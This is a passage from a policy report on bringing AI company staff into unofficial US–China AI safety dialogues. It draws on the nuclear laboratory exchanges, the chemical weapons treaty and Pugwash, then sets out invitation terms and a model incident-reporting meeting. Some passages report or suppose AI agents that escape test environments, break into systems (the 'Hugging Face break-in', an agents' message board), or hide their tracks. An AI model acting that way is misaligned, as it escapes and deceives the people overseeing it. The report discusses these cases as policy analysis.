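The pessimistic view is that state ties deprive a Track II meeting of the personal opinions and privacy it is supposed to offer. A Chinese employee who needs approval to travel and whose company needs approval for its products has good reason to repeat official positions. And if security officers ask what the Americans said, the employee will probably tell them.

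The optimistic view is that unofficial talks have no power of their own, so they need participants who can reach people in power. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's Liang to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, a chance few professors get. Cheng and Lim find that companies help shape the rules that govern them. For the same reason, one of the Americans at the Thailand talks didn't mind being reported on.

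Both views can be correct about the same person, and which one matters more depends on the topic. If an American explains how a company investigates an accident, a Chinese official reading about it does no harm and may do some good. But if the American reveals that an unreleased model is good at hacking, it could be dangerous for that official to find out. The better protection is to keep such secrets out of the meeting, since a Chinese professor could report them too.

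Knowing exactly whom a Chinese engineer speaks for also matters less than it seems. Suppose someone from Alibaba says that developers should tell each other when a model escapes its test environment. If this is a personal view, the Americans have learned that an expert inside Alibaba takes the danger seriously. If officials approved the remark in advance, the Americans have learned something about the Chinese government, which is arguably more valuable. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat the remark as a promise. Listeners can learn most from remarks that the speaker had reason not to make, such as Tang's admission that China might be falling further behind.

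### Do American staff represent their government?

A Chinese participant also has grounds to ask whom the American company staff represent. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, the US Army had made several technology executives part-time officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. A former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

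American developers also let the government test some of their models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners" and that everything they had done was voluntary, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But less than a month later, the government ordered Anthropic to end foreigners' access to two of its models. A company that depended on the government for contracts and chip policy had reasons to cooperate even before that order.

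American and Chinese companies differ most clearly in what happens when they refuse their government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and in early 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a penalty designed mainly for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one.

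The US government punished Anthropic severely for disagreeing with it, which has probably made other AI companies warier of doing the same. But Anthropic argued its case in public, won part of it in court and went on criticising government policy. No Chinese AI company is known to have done anything similar. When Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, they stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group within two weeks, and he largely disappeared from public life for months.

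The table compares the two countries. Whether a difference is one of kind or only of degree is a judgement.

| Tie | Chinese company staff | American company staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political organisation at work | The ruling party has branches inside companies | No equivalent, though a few executives hold military or advisory posts | Kind |
| Government money | Minority shareholdings, state customers and subsidies | Mainly contracts | Degree |
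| Helping intelligence agencies | A general duty on every citizen | Specific legal orders, which companies can challenge in court | Kind |
| Checks before release | Compulsory for many public products | Mostly voluntary, but the government has used export rules to restrict a model | Degree |
| Foreign travel | Some leading staff need approval, as do some of their families | Staff with security clearances must report trips and may need approval | Degree, but many more private staff are affected in China |
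| Opposing the government | Rare and dangerous | Possible, though sometimes expensive | Kind |

Reporting back to the government falls between the two categories. American participants in Track II often brief officials after a trip, and the CIA has long asked Americans returning from abroad to share what they learned, though they can refuse. Chinese and American participants should therefore expect an account of the meeting to reach the other side's government.

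## What happened when industry and laboratory employees joined earlier talks?

In the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories did useful work together on protecting nuclear material, even though each side assumed the other would report back to its government. A spying scandal ended the exchange. Chemical manufacturers helped design inspections for the treaty that banned chemical weapons, and Soviet and Western scientists met at the Pugwash Conferences. Employees contributed most when they had a narrow practical problem to solve, such as how to inspect a factory without exposing its secrets.

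### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The exchange grew out of a friendship between Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University, and a future Los Alamos scientist he had met in Copenhagen in the 1960s. From 1978 Yang helped connect Los Alamos with China's weapons programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's history of these contacts. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he knows the story well but also has a reputation to defend. In 1994 Yang told him that a visiting scientist could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, while an official would have to contact the military authorities, and that there could be "no mixing".

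That July, the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up a formal programme between three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, calls it "unofficial in nature" because no officials took part in the exchanges. But six US government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, supervised it closely. They let the scientists discuss how to guard and account for nuclear material, verify arms-control treaties and control nuclear exports. Weapon design was off limits. Each country paid its own costs.

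The laboratories added their own precautions. At Lawrence Livermore, security staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American scientists before they travelled and questioned them when they returned. Delegations to China brought their own interpreters, and members spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

The main result was a joint demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. The scientists installed a modern security system in a vault containing nuclear material to show Chinese officials how it worked. The Chinese side supplied the vault, the material and instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The two sides also published a guide to the subject in English and Chinese.

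An earlier workshop suggests how employees can influence policy at home. In August 1997, American scientists explained to the Chinese academy how weapons laboratories help the US government decide which nuclear technology to control. Eighteen Chinese scientists attended. Afterwards, an academy representative said its experts should play a similar role in China, because they knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". As Prindle notes, China issued new rules on nuclear exports that same week, so the workshop can't have inspired them, but it may have helped scientists apply them.

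The Chinese side also turned down some proposals. The Americans proposed a joint study of vibrations from mine blasts, so that the monitors of a nuclear test ban wouldn't mistake them for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests refused because the data might reveal how powerful its past tests had been. This fear was reasonable, since American visitors had already learned enough about the tunnels at China's test site to improve US estimates of those explosions, according to AFSA, the association of American diplomats. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked on intelligence.

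The hosts were friendly but didn't tell their guests everything. When Hecker visited the academy in October 1994, he found its scientists candid and willing to discuss sensitive subjects. He learned much later that the academy had tested a nuclear weapon that week. An AI researcher could be equally open about safety while saying nothing about a model their company was about to release.

### The Cox Report

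The inquiry that ended the exchange began in 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine whether two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles. Loral's engineers had helped investigate a Chinese rocket crash in 1996. The government later accused both companies of breaking export rules, and Loral paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million. Their case is a warning for AI companies, since an engineer who explains why a system failed may also help a rival build a more capable one.

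That autumn, the committee also began investigating the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA a document with details of the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen secrets about seven warheads, and that scientific visits made it easier to collect such information. According to the Arms Control Association, China denied stealing any nuclear secrets and said plenty of information was public.

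The committee described the kind of leak that could easily happen at an AI dialogue. During an exchange in China, local scientists pressed an American for the solution to a weapons problem. The American knew the answer was classified and offered an analogy instead, but immediately saw that the scientists had understood the hint.

It is unclear how much China gained from spying, and even harder to attribute any gain to this programme. An expert panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work, but that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. This is true of the most famous accusations, but Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing on classified information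 during a trip to China. He had drawn diagrams while answering questions at a lecture in 1985, nine years before the programme and its safeguards existed.

The Jeremiah panel recommended a separate study of the risks and benefits of laboratory contacts, but by then politicians had lost patience with such contacts. American agencies and Congress discouraged them, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories. The scandal also hurt individuals. Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist, and he spent months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him, though Hecker considers his security violations egregious.

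Chinese weapons scientists suffered too. Many people in China believed the report and concluded that their national heroes had stolen their best ideas. Hecker heard that even some relatives and friends seemed to believe it. When American officials tried to revive the programme a few years later, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". The Bush administration would agree only that it had been legal, and the weapons academy mostly stayed out of later cooperation.

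University contacts lasted longer. John Lewis, a Stanford professor, kept his access to Chinese nuclear experts throughout the scandal. Hecker left Los Alamos for Stanford in 2005 and spent much of the next two decades running workshops with the people he had known at the academy. They discussed nuclear terrorism and North Korea, and both sides briefed their governments. This is good evidence for inviting former employees, who can offer much of an insider's expertise without involving the employer.

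AI companies could adopt the laboratories' practice of agreeing on permitted topics before anyone travels. But careful rules didn't protect the programme from a scandal that started elsewhere, and the distillation dispute could similarly harm AI dialogues. The laboratories also had the advantage of selling nothing and working for the government, so the officials who owned the secrets could decide what to share. An AI company has to protect its own secrets from competitors even when the government has no objection.

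China may also have learned from the exchange how American laboratories trained people and organised research, which no security officer would have classified. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors cared more about this than about particular secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, although it probably learned more from Chinese scientists who had studied or worked in the United States than from the exchange. An AI employee's harmless-sounding account of how a company runs its research could be valuable in the same way.

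### The chemical industry and the treaty

Many useful chemicals can also be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. A treaty banning chemical weapons therefore needed a way to check private factories. By the 1980s, negotiators in Geneva were stuck on how to separate legitimate chemicals from dangerous ones and how to enforce a ban, according to *The Australia Group at 40* in Pearls and Irritations.

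Chemical companies began taking an active part in the negotiations in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian agency that implements the treaty. That June, Australia submitted a paper, listed in the CBW Events archive, on a trial inspection of a chemical plant. Governments later held more trial inspections, in which inspectors tested the proposed rules at real sites.

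In September 1989, Australia brought chemical manufacturers together with about 70 governments in Canberra. The companies had disagreed about whether to accept inspections, but they issued a joint statement supporting a ban on chemical weapons. An Australian industry delegate called it the global industry's first statement on any subject, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Unlike Track II participants, these delegates openly represented their industry, which made their support more valuable to governments. The ICCA, the industry's international association, later said that the treaty had its "full and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' earlier disagreements.

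The companies' main worry was that an inspector might learn how they made a profitable product and tell a competitor. OTA, an office that advised Congress on technology, concluded in 1993 that checking compliance unavoidably had to be traded off against protecting trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. The trial inspections helped identify ways to do this. IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, drew on them when it studied how to improve the draft treaty's rules on confidential information.

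The final treaty gave companies several protections. During a short-notice inspection, for example, a site may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. It may also ask inspectors to test a sample only for banned or restricted chemicals, so that they can learn what they need to know without learning the company's recipe.

Besides secrecy, American companies worried about legal liability, trade restrictions and the cost of complying, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. It limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so manufacturers in those countries could lose customers abroad.

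Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, calls support from industry and civil society critical to many countries' decisions to ratify it. Some American politicians remained unconvinced. The opening speaker at a 1997 hearing (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) warned that foreign competitors could use inspections for industrial espionage, but the Senate approved the treaty.

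AI companies could copy the trial inspections. An American and a Chinese company could each let a neutral team rehearse an audit on a model that is already public, then explain which parts of the audit exposed too much. Company staff would be especially useful here because they know what they need to hide, but the inspectors should decide whether they can still do their job without seeing it.

The chemical industry's willingness to support a ban is a much weaker precedent. Few chemical companies wanted to sell nerve gas, so a ban required little of them beyond paperwork and inspections. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the product that AI companies are competing to build. Chemical inspectors also work from an agreed list of substances, and nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may require inspectors to learn what the company wants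 to keep secret.

### The Pugwash Conferences

In 1955, Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the conferences have continued since. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, participants speak in a personal capacity. Some early participants had worked on the atomic bomb, but most had no employer whose sales depended on the outcome of the talks.

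The Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did, which Guest and colleagues see as a precedent for AI dialogues with China. The ties limited what the Soviet scientists could say but gave some of them access to policymakers. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes how Soviet scientists could influence policy as long as they kept the leader's favour, while people who challenged the government risked prison. Western scientists could speak more freely but had less influence on their governments than mass protest movements did.

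Funding soon caused trouble. Most of the wealthy people the organisers asked for help had given little or refused, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist whose friendliness towards the Soviet Union made him a controversial sponsor, agreed to pay for the first conference if it took place in Pugwash, his birthplace. In September 1960 he announced that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department wouldn't let Chinese physicists into the United States. The historian Sachse writes that this was "the last straw" for the three Americans on the organising committee, who reacted more strongly than the government did.

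The organisers distanced themselves from Eaton and then struggled to raise money. His case suggests that a sponsor can damage a dialogue just by appearing to speak for it. An AI company that both funded a US–China dialogue and sent staff to it would create a similar problem, especially if its chief executive often made speeches about China.

Some participants also faced suspicion at home. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff report that treated the conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. It is hard to say how many careers suffered, partly because historians have paid less attention to the role of anticommunism, as Rubinson (2019) points out in *Pugwash literature review*. Harm to individuals is much better documented at the nuclear laboratories.

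Historians also find it difficult to measure what Pugwash achieved. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) discuss a distinction between influencing government policy directly and doing so through other people, and the second kind of influence is especially hard to trace. An online summary, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, says a literature review found "relatively strong evidence" that the conferences played a key role in the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But Peace Magazine credits public protests with a major part in the 1963 treaty. Both could have helped, since protesters can make leaders want an agreement while scientists work out how to verify it.

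In the same period, the British Atomic Scientists' Association had vice presidents who were close to the establishment. After Britain decided to build its own bomb, they in effect vetoed any antinuclear statement. The association lost its influence and dissolved in 1959, according to *The early days of Pugwash* in Physics Today. Company employees could weaken an AI dialogue's joint statements in the same way if every participant had to approve the text.

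## Which staff should be invited, and on what terms?

A convenor can learn much of what company staff know without giving companies control over the results. For example, they can invite a few safety researchers, question them about how their companies work, and have them leave while everyone else writes the recommendations. This prevents the kind of veto that the vice presidents of the British Atomic Scientists' Association used. Former employees and independent evaluators can supply some of the same knowledge with fewer conflicts of interest. The terms of the meeting matter as much as the guest list, but most terms that make a meeting safer also make people say less.

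### Seven options

The ratings in this table are judgements. "Legal exposure" covers confidentiality, export rules and competition law.

| Option | Technical knowledge | Influence on the employer | Conflict of interest | Legal exposure | Finding a Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company staff | Low on unreleased models | Low | Low | Low | Easy |
| Briefings only | Moderate; the company decides what to include | Low to moderate | High when the company writes the briefing | Low; lawyers can check a text first | Fairly easy |
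| Safety researchers | High | Low, but higher for heads of teams | Moderate | High | Hard; Chinese companies have mostly sent founders and chief scientists |
| Policy staff | High on procedures, low on models | Moderate | High | Moderate | Fairly easy |
| Executives | Moderate | High | High | High, especially under competition law | Possible, but leading figures may need approval to travel |
| Former employees | High at first, but soon out of date | Low | Low to moderate; some keep shares | Moderate; confidentiality agreements continue | Possible |
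| Independent evaluators who have worked inside companies | High on the models they tested | Low to moderate | Low to moderate; they need the company's permission to return | Moderate | Hard |

Excluding company staff matters more when the subject is how to test a model or report an accident than when it is how navies investigate collisions, where little is lost without them. China-US Focus suggests that even future sessions on military AI could usefully include industry representatives.

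Briefings can go in either direction. In October 2026, Concordia AI staff visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a Politico story. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

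That kind of visit reaches many employees at once, and none of them has to meet a competitor. But Concordia can only report second-hand what an engineer at Moonshot thinks. It would also have to avoid carrying one company's promises about a slowdown to another, because of competition law.

A company can also send a written briefing to a dialogue. This is the safest way to share unpublished facts, because the company's lawyers can check every sentence. But the company leaves out whatever it finds embarrassing, and nobody is there to answer follow-up questions.

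Among current employees, the head of a safety team is often the best choice, because that person knows the work and can change some of it. The participants listed on the website of Singapore's 2025 conference on AI safety research include Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Chaochao Lu, who leads work on safe AI at Shanghai AI Laboratory (SCAI, 2025). Lu's laboratory is state-backed, so the two were not exact counterparts.

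Evaluators are a good substitute for staff when a dialogue concerns a particular incident. The METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could explain it without defending OpenAI's decisions. But OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, so they presumably can't share that information in Singapore either. No Chinese evaluator seems to have described an investigation inside a Chinese company in similar detail.

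### What Guest, Aird and Heide look for

Guest and colleagues want participants who:

- see the problem realistically, including how hard it may be to solve;
- tend to follow the rules of the meeting;
- have good connections to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence;
- are ready to look beyond official positions;
- want to solve the problem;
- have good interpersonal skills;
- seem thoughtful, honest and trustworthy to others.

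The list is adapted from two handbooks on unofficial diplomacy that mostly concern violent conflicts, so it doesn't cover shares, trade secrets or employers. A convenor inviting company staff has to add those.

Two of the criteria conflict for company staff. An executive has the best connections but is the least able to look beyond the company's official position. A junior researcher may speak more freely but have no influence at work. Inviting one of each from the same company would help only if the junior person can speak without the executive in the room.

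Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with varied opinions of the other country, so that neither hawks nor doves dominate. By that standard, Anthropic's hard line on China is no reason to exclude its staff. An Anthropic researcher who supports the chip controls but wants to compare safety practices could make the dialogue more credible in Washington than someone who opposes the controls would.

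A convenor who plans several meetings must also decide how often to change the participants. New people bring new contacts and expertise, but returning participants already know the rules and each other. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has kept what Brookings calls "consistent teams" since 2019, and they have built a shared glossary. Keeping the same team would be harder with company staff, who change jobs often. A convenor could invite specific people rather than whoever holds a given job, so that a researcher who leaves OpenAI can keep attending.

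### Should capabilities researchers stay away?

Guest and colleagues suggest that convenors consider admitting only researchers who don't directly advance the capabilities frontier, if capabilities researchers don't seem particularly valuable to the dialogue.

There are good reasons to follow the suggestion. These researchers know the secrets that would help a rival most, and they can't reveal them by accident at a meeting they don't attend. Employers and governments would also find it easier to approve a meeting without them. Guest and colleagues also worry that talking about how dangerous AI could become tells people how powerful it could become, which makes some listeners want it sooner. People who build AI may steer a conversation towards its potential.

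The main objection is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A safety researcher may know as much about an unreleased model as the colleagues who built it. A company could also get around the rule by changing someone's job title.

A strict rule would also have kept out some of the Chinese company staff who have taken safety most seriously in public, such as Tang Jie of Zhipu and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. Both companies exist to build more capable models. If Americans sent safety specialists and Chinese companies had none to send, the Chinese side would have only professors.

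Capabilities researchers may also be the people who most need to attend. They decide, for example, whether to give an agent internet access during training. A warning from a foreign colleague could matter more to them than to a safety researcher who already agrees with it.

It therefore makes more sense to exclude capabilities researchers from particular sessions than from the whole dialogue. They have little to add to a discussion of who should receive an incident report, and inviting them to a workshop on testing models for hacking would be risky. They could be valuable in a session on how quickly published results have improved. The convenor should ask what each person has worked on during the past year, because a job title is less informative.

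### Choosing the person

If the company chooses whom to send, that person will have permission to attend and probably some legal advice. But the company is likely to choose someone loyal and good at saying little. If the dialogue's organisers choose, the guest may speak more openly, but an employee who goes without the company's permission risks their job.

As a compromise, the convenor could name three people and let the company pick one. The company could refuse all three, but it couldn't send a lobbyist instead. This reduces the risk of getting a spokesperson, but it also makes the guest somewhat less candid, because an employee who knows that the company picked them will want to justify its trust. Officials may have the final say over which senior Chinese staff attend. A convenor should ask early, have second choices ready, and be prepared to get no explanation when someone can't come.

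Participants should then agree in writing that they speak in a personal capacity. This makes listeners less likely to mistake an opinion for a company promise, and it increases candour. The drawback is that nobody can rely on what they hear. To limit misunderstandings, the chair could ask company staff to say at the start which decisions they can affect. A researcher might answer, "I can change how my team runs a test, but not when we release a model."

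### Disclosing interests

Each participant should also complete a one-page form for the others to read before the meeting. It would list their employer, advisory posts, government contracts they work on, and holdings in AI companies. To protect their privacy, participants could give the value of their holdings only as zero, less than a year's salary, or more. Professors and former officials should complete the form too, since some advise or invest in AI companies.

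Disclosure helps listeners judge advice about chips or licensing, but it does little to remove the speaker's bias. It could also lead listeners to dismiss a true statement because the speaker is rich. Some people will stay away rather than reveal their holdings. Chinese participants may be reluctant to write down their government ties, so the disclosure form should ask only about ties that are already public or that they are free to disclose.

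None of the US–China dialogues that publish their membership seems to publish such forms. The dialogue on the digital economy lists each delegate's job, which shows who employs them but not what shares they own.

### Lawyers and the agenda

Lawyers who know competition law and export rules in both countries should read the agenda before the convenor sends it out. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action can deter even useful cooperation, so a legal review could bring in companies that would otherwise refuse to attend.

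The Frontier Model Forum offers the best-documented example of such a review. In March 2025, its member companies agreed to share some information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that it had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover. They settled on three kinds of information:

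- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The members have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum says this helped them make their systems safer, but gives no example. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, but doesn't say whether any would be Chinese.

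A US–China dialogue can copy the Forum's method but not its list of what to share. The Forum's members are all American companies that signed an agreement, and it built secure systems for them. Much of what they share would be dangerous to reveal to a foreign rival, including new ways to bypass a safeguard and evidence that a model can hack. The Forum's three categories are therefore close to a list of what an American employee should not discuss in Singapore.

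Legal review takes time and makes discussion less candid. Lawyers tend to remove the questions that would produce the most interesting answers, and people speak more stiffly with a lawyer in the room. A convenor can't spend a year preparing for every two-day meeting, but could have a lawyer write one set of rules to reuse. The lawyer should work for the convenor, because a company's lawyer is there to protect that company.

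### Barred subjects

The convenor should give participants a short list of subjects to avoid. Guest and Williams identify topics that people can usually discuss without revealing secrets, and explain what could make each one risky. The table lists limits for a meeting, based on some of their warnings.

| Participants may discuss | They must stop before |
|---|---|
| How a company organises audits and red teams | Details that reveal a model's design or training data |
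| Dangers that researchers have described in published work | Problems seen only in unreleased models |
| When to delay publishing a risky paper | How a company protects its model weights |
| How groups of AI agents can fail together | Non-public details of the systems involved |
| Lessons from each country's AI rules | Unpublished results that show which danger is most urgent |

The list should also bar discussion of future release dates, prices and the cost of safeguards, because of competition law. It should bar discussion of ways to detect distillation too, since a Chinese participant could use them to avoid being caught.

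A clear list of off-limits subjects protects the employee as well as the company, because someone under pressure to answer can point to a rule that everyone accepted. But the list may also lead people to avoid harmless subjects close to the limits. A list that is too specific can leak information, since participants may guess why a company asked the convenor to add a particular kind of cyberattack. All companies should therefore get the same list, worded in general terms.

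### Telling governments

Like the organisers of the 2023 Geneva meetings, the convenor should brief both governments beforehand on the meeting's date, location, topic and participants. Advance notice makes it harder to accuse participants of secret diplomacy, and gives officials a chance to warn of restrictions the convenor doesn't know about.

It may also make Chinese experts more willing to attend. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that "buy-in from Beijing" matters a lot in AI talks, as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He was talking about official dialogue, but a Chinese engineer has at least as much reason to want approval for an unofficial one.

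Government involvement could make participants much less candid. Officials may brief them on what to say, and they may speak as though officials were listening. The convenor can limit this by sending both governments the same short notice and not asking either to approve the agenda. In practice, an official who objects can still stop the Chinese staff from travelling.

### What participants may report back

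The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is stricter than the Chatham House Rule about how people may use what they hear. Members may use shared information only for purposes such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

A dialogue could combine the two by letting participants take safety lessons home without naming the speaker, and asking them not to use anything they learn to improve a product or win customers. This would ease a company's fear of helping its competitors, but a convenor could almost never prove that someone had broken the rule.

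The convenor should also warn participants, before they accept, that both governments may learn what they say. This will make them more guarded, but a false promise of secrecy would be worse, because it might lead them to reveal things they would otherwise withhold.

### Whether to publish names

Convenors have handled publicity in different ways. The dialogue on the digital economy keeps its discussions off the record, but it also published its delegates' names after its 2024 round in Washington, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows. A convenor could also borrow methods from dialogues that weren't between the United States and China. Examples appear in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background paper for a meeting of its Forum for Cooperation on AI, and in *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on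 the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from CISS, the Tsinghua centre.

| Dialogue | Names | What the convenor publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on the digital economy | Both delegations, with their jobs | Joint recommendations |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Everyone who signs, with their employers | A joint statement |
| Singapore conference, 2025 | Participants, with their jobs and employers | Research priorities |
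| Brookings and Tsinghua | Some participants have identified themselves | A glossary and articles |
| Brookings' Forum for Cooperation on AI | Remarks stay anonymous | The background paper sent to participants |
| CISS's China–Europe dialogue | The summary credits points to "participants" in general | A summary of the main points |

Publishing names lets outsiders see who might have influenced a recommendation, and can add legitimacy. Guest and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. Its main organiser thought inviting journalists had kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else.

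Company staff have more to fear from publicity than most other participants. A member of Congress might attack an American engineer for meeting someone from Alibaba, and a Chinese engineer could get into trouble over a sentence in the final text. Withholding their names but not their roles wouldn't help much, since few people run safety teams at frontier companies.

A convenor could publish how many company staff attended and which companies they work for, and name only the staff who agree to be named. The companies and their staff would need to consent to this before the meeting, because the Chatham House Rule normally protects affiliations too. Outsiders would then know whose interests might have influenced the discussion. However, staff whose colleagues could guess that they had attended would be somewhat less candid.

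### A two-day meeting on reporting AI incidents

Suppose two convenors, one American and one Chinese, want to recommend how companies should report serious AI incidents to governments. China Daily reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings audience he hoped the official talks would create a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. An unofficial group could work out what a useful first message about such an incident would contain.

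The Frontier Model Forum's paper distinguishes three activities: sharing information, which companies do voluntarily to prevent future problems; reporting an incident to an authority; and responding to an incident as it happens. The agenda for this meeting would be limited to reporting.

The convenors invite 16 people to Singapore:

- four company staff, two from an American developer and two from a Chinese one;
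- two former employees of other AI companies, one from each country, who no longer hold shares in any;
- two evaluators, one from each country;
- four academics, two from each country;
- two former officials, one from each country;
- two people from other countries who have worked on accident reporting in aviation and nuclear energy.

Each company sends one person who responds to incidents and one manager who can change the company's procedures. A single company can't speak for a whole industry, but inviting two American rivals would create more legal risk. The American company probably shouldn't be OpenAI if the Hugging Face break-in is on the agenda, since OpenAI's lawyers would want its staff to stick closely to the published reports. Two chairs run the meeting, and interpreters and the convenors' lawyer also attend. If a Chinese participant can't get approval to travel, the convenors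 could offer a video link, though people may say less if they fear being recorded.

Company staff attend on day one. In the morning, the chairs read out the terms, and the group agrees on English and Chinese definitions of "incident" and "near miss". The group begins with a case in which criminals use AI to attack a port, because Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that Chinese authorities are more likely to support work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than proposals about AI escaping human control. The group discusses loss of control next, because the Beijing delegates of 2025 did want a dialogue on it.

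In the afternoon, company staff work through a hypothetical case. A software company in Hangzhou finds an AI agent in its systems at 2 a.m. and can see only that the agent is running on rented American servers. The chairs ask whom the Chinese company would call, what evidence would let an American developer recognise its own agent, and how long a search would take. Staff answer from published procedures or facts their companies have cleared.

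They then compare the case with the public record of the Hugging Face break-in. People who investigate such incidents could say which details in Hugging Face's first announcement might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner. Chan recommends starting with public information like this and gradually sharing more.

Guest and colleagues encourage shared meals because they build trust, but meals are harder to supervise, and the chairs can't monitor every conversation. The chairs can simply remind everyone that the barred subjects are still off limits.

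On the morning of the second day, the four company employees leave, and the other 12 participants draft recommendations on what companies must report, to whom and how soon. The employees have an interest in light rules, since their companies would have to follow them. Their absence also avoids any suggestion that competitors are negotiating with each other.

The group should still consider what companies want. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. OpenAI's mistaken first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in supports this. The group could recommend that companies send a brief notice within 24 hours, saying what has happened and whether it is still going on, and provide an explanation a month later.

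The Forum also wants narrow definitions, so that minor events don't hide serious ones, and thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses. That is more debatable, because under a narrow rule OpenAI might not have had to report the agents' message board when one of its teams noticed it in May. The 12 participants might decide that companies should report an agent that escapes a test environment even if it does no damage.

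In the afternoon, company staff return to read the draft. They can point out mistakes and explain which deadlines they couldn't meet, but they don't vote or sign. The convenors publish any objection the group rejects, without naming the person who made it. Companies may feel less bound by a text their staff didn't approve, but governments will have more reason to trust it.

A chair must interrupt as soon as someone begins to reveal unpublished information on a barred subject, or makes a company's plans depend on what a rival does. If the American engineer says, "Our next model would have hidden its tracks better," the chair stops the discussion before anyone can ask how. If the Chinese manager says, "We'll delay our release until this system exists if you will," the chair stops the American from answering.

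After either remark, the session should end, even if the agenda is unfinished. If it continued, listeners could learn more from what the engineer then avoids, or the managers could return to the offer in vaguer words. The lawyer should speak privately to the person who made the remark and tell them to inform their own company's lawyers that day. The meeting can resume later on a different subject, without that person if necessary.

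The chairs should also stop the meeting if a real incident begins, because the people in Singapore have no authority to manage an emergency, even if they know each other well by then. If the American company learns that one of its agents has broken into a Chinese network, its staff should leave to help their colleagues, and the company should contact the victim and the authorities directly.
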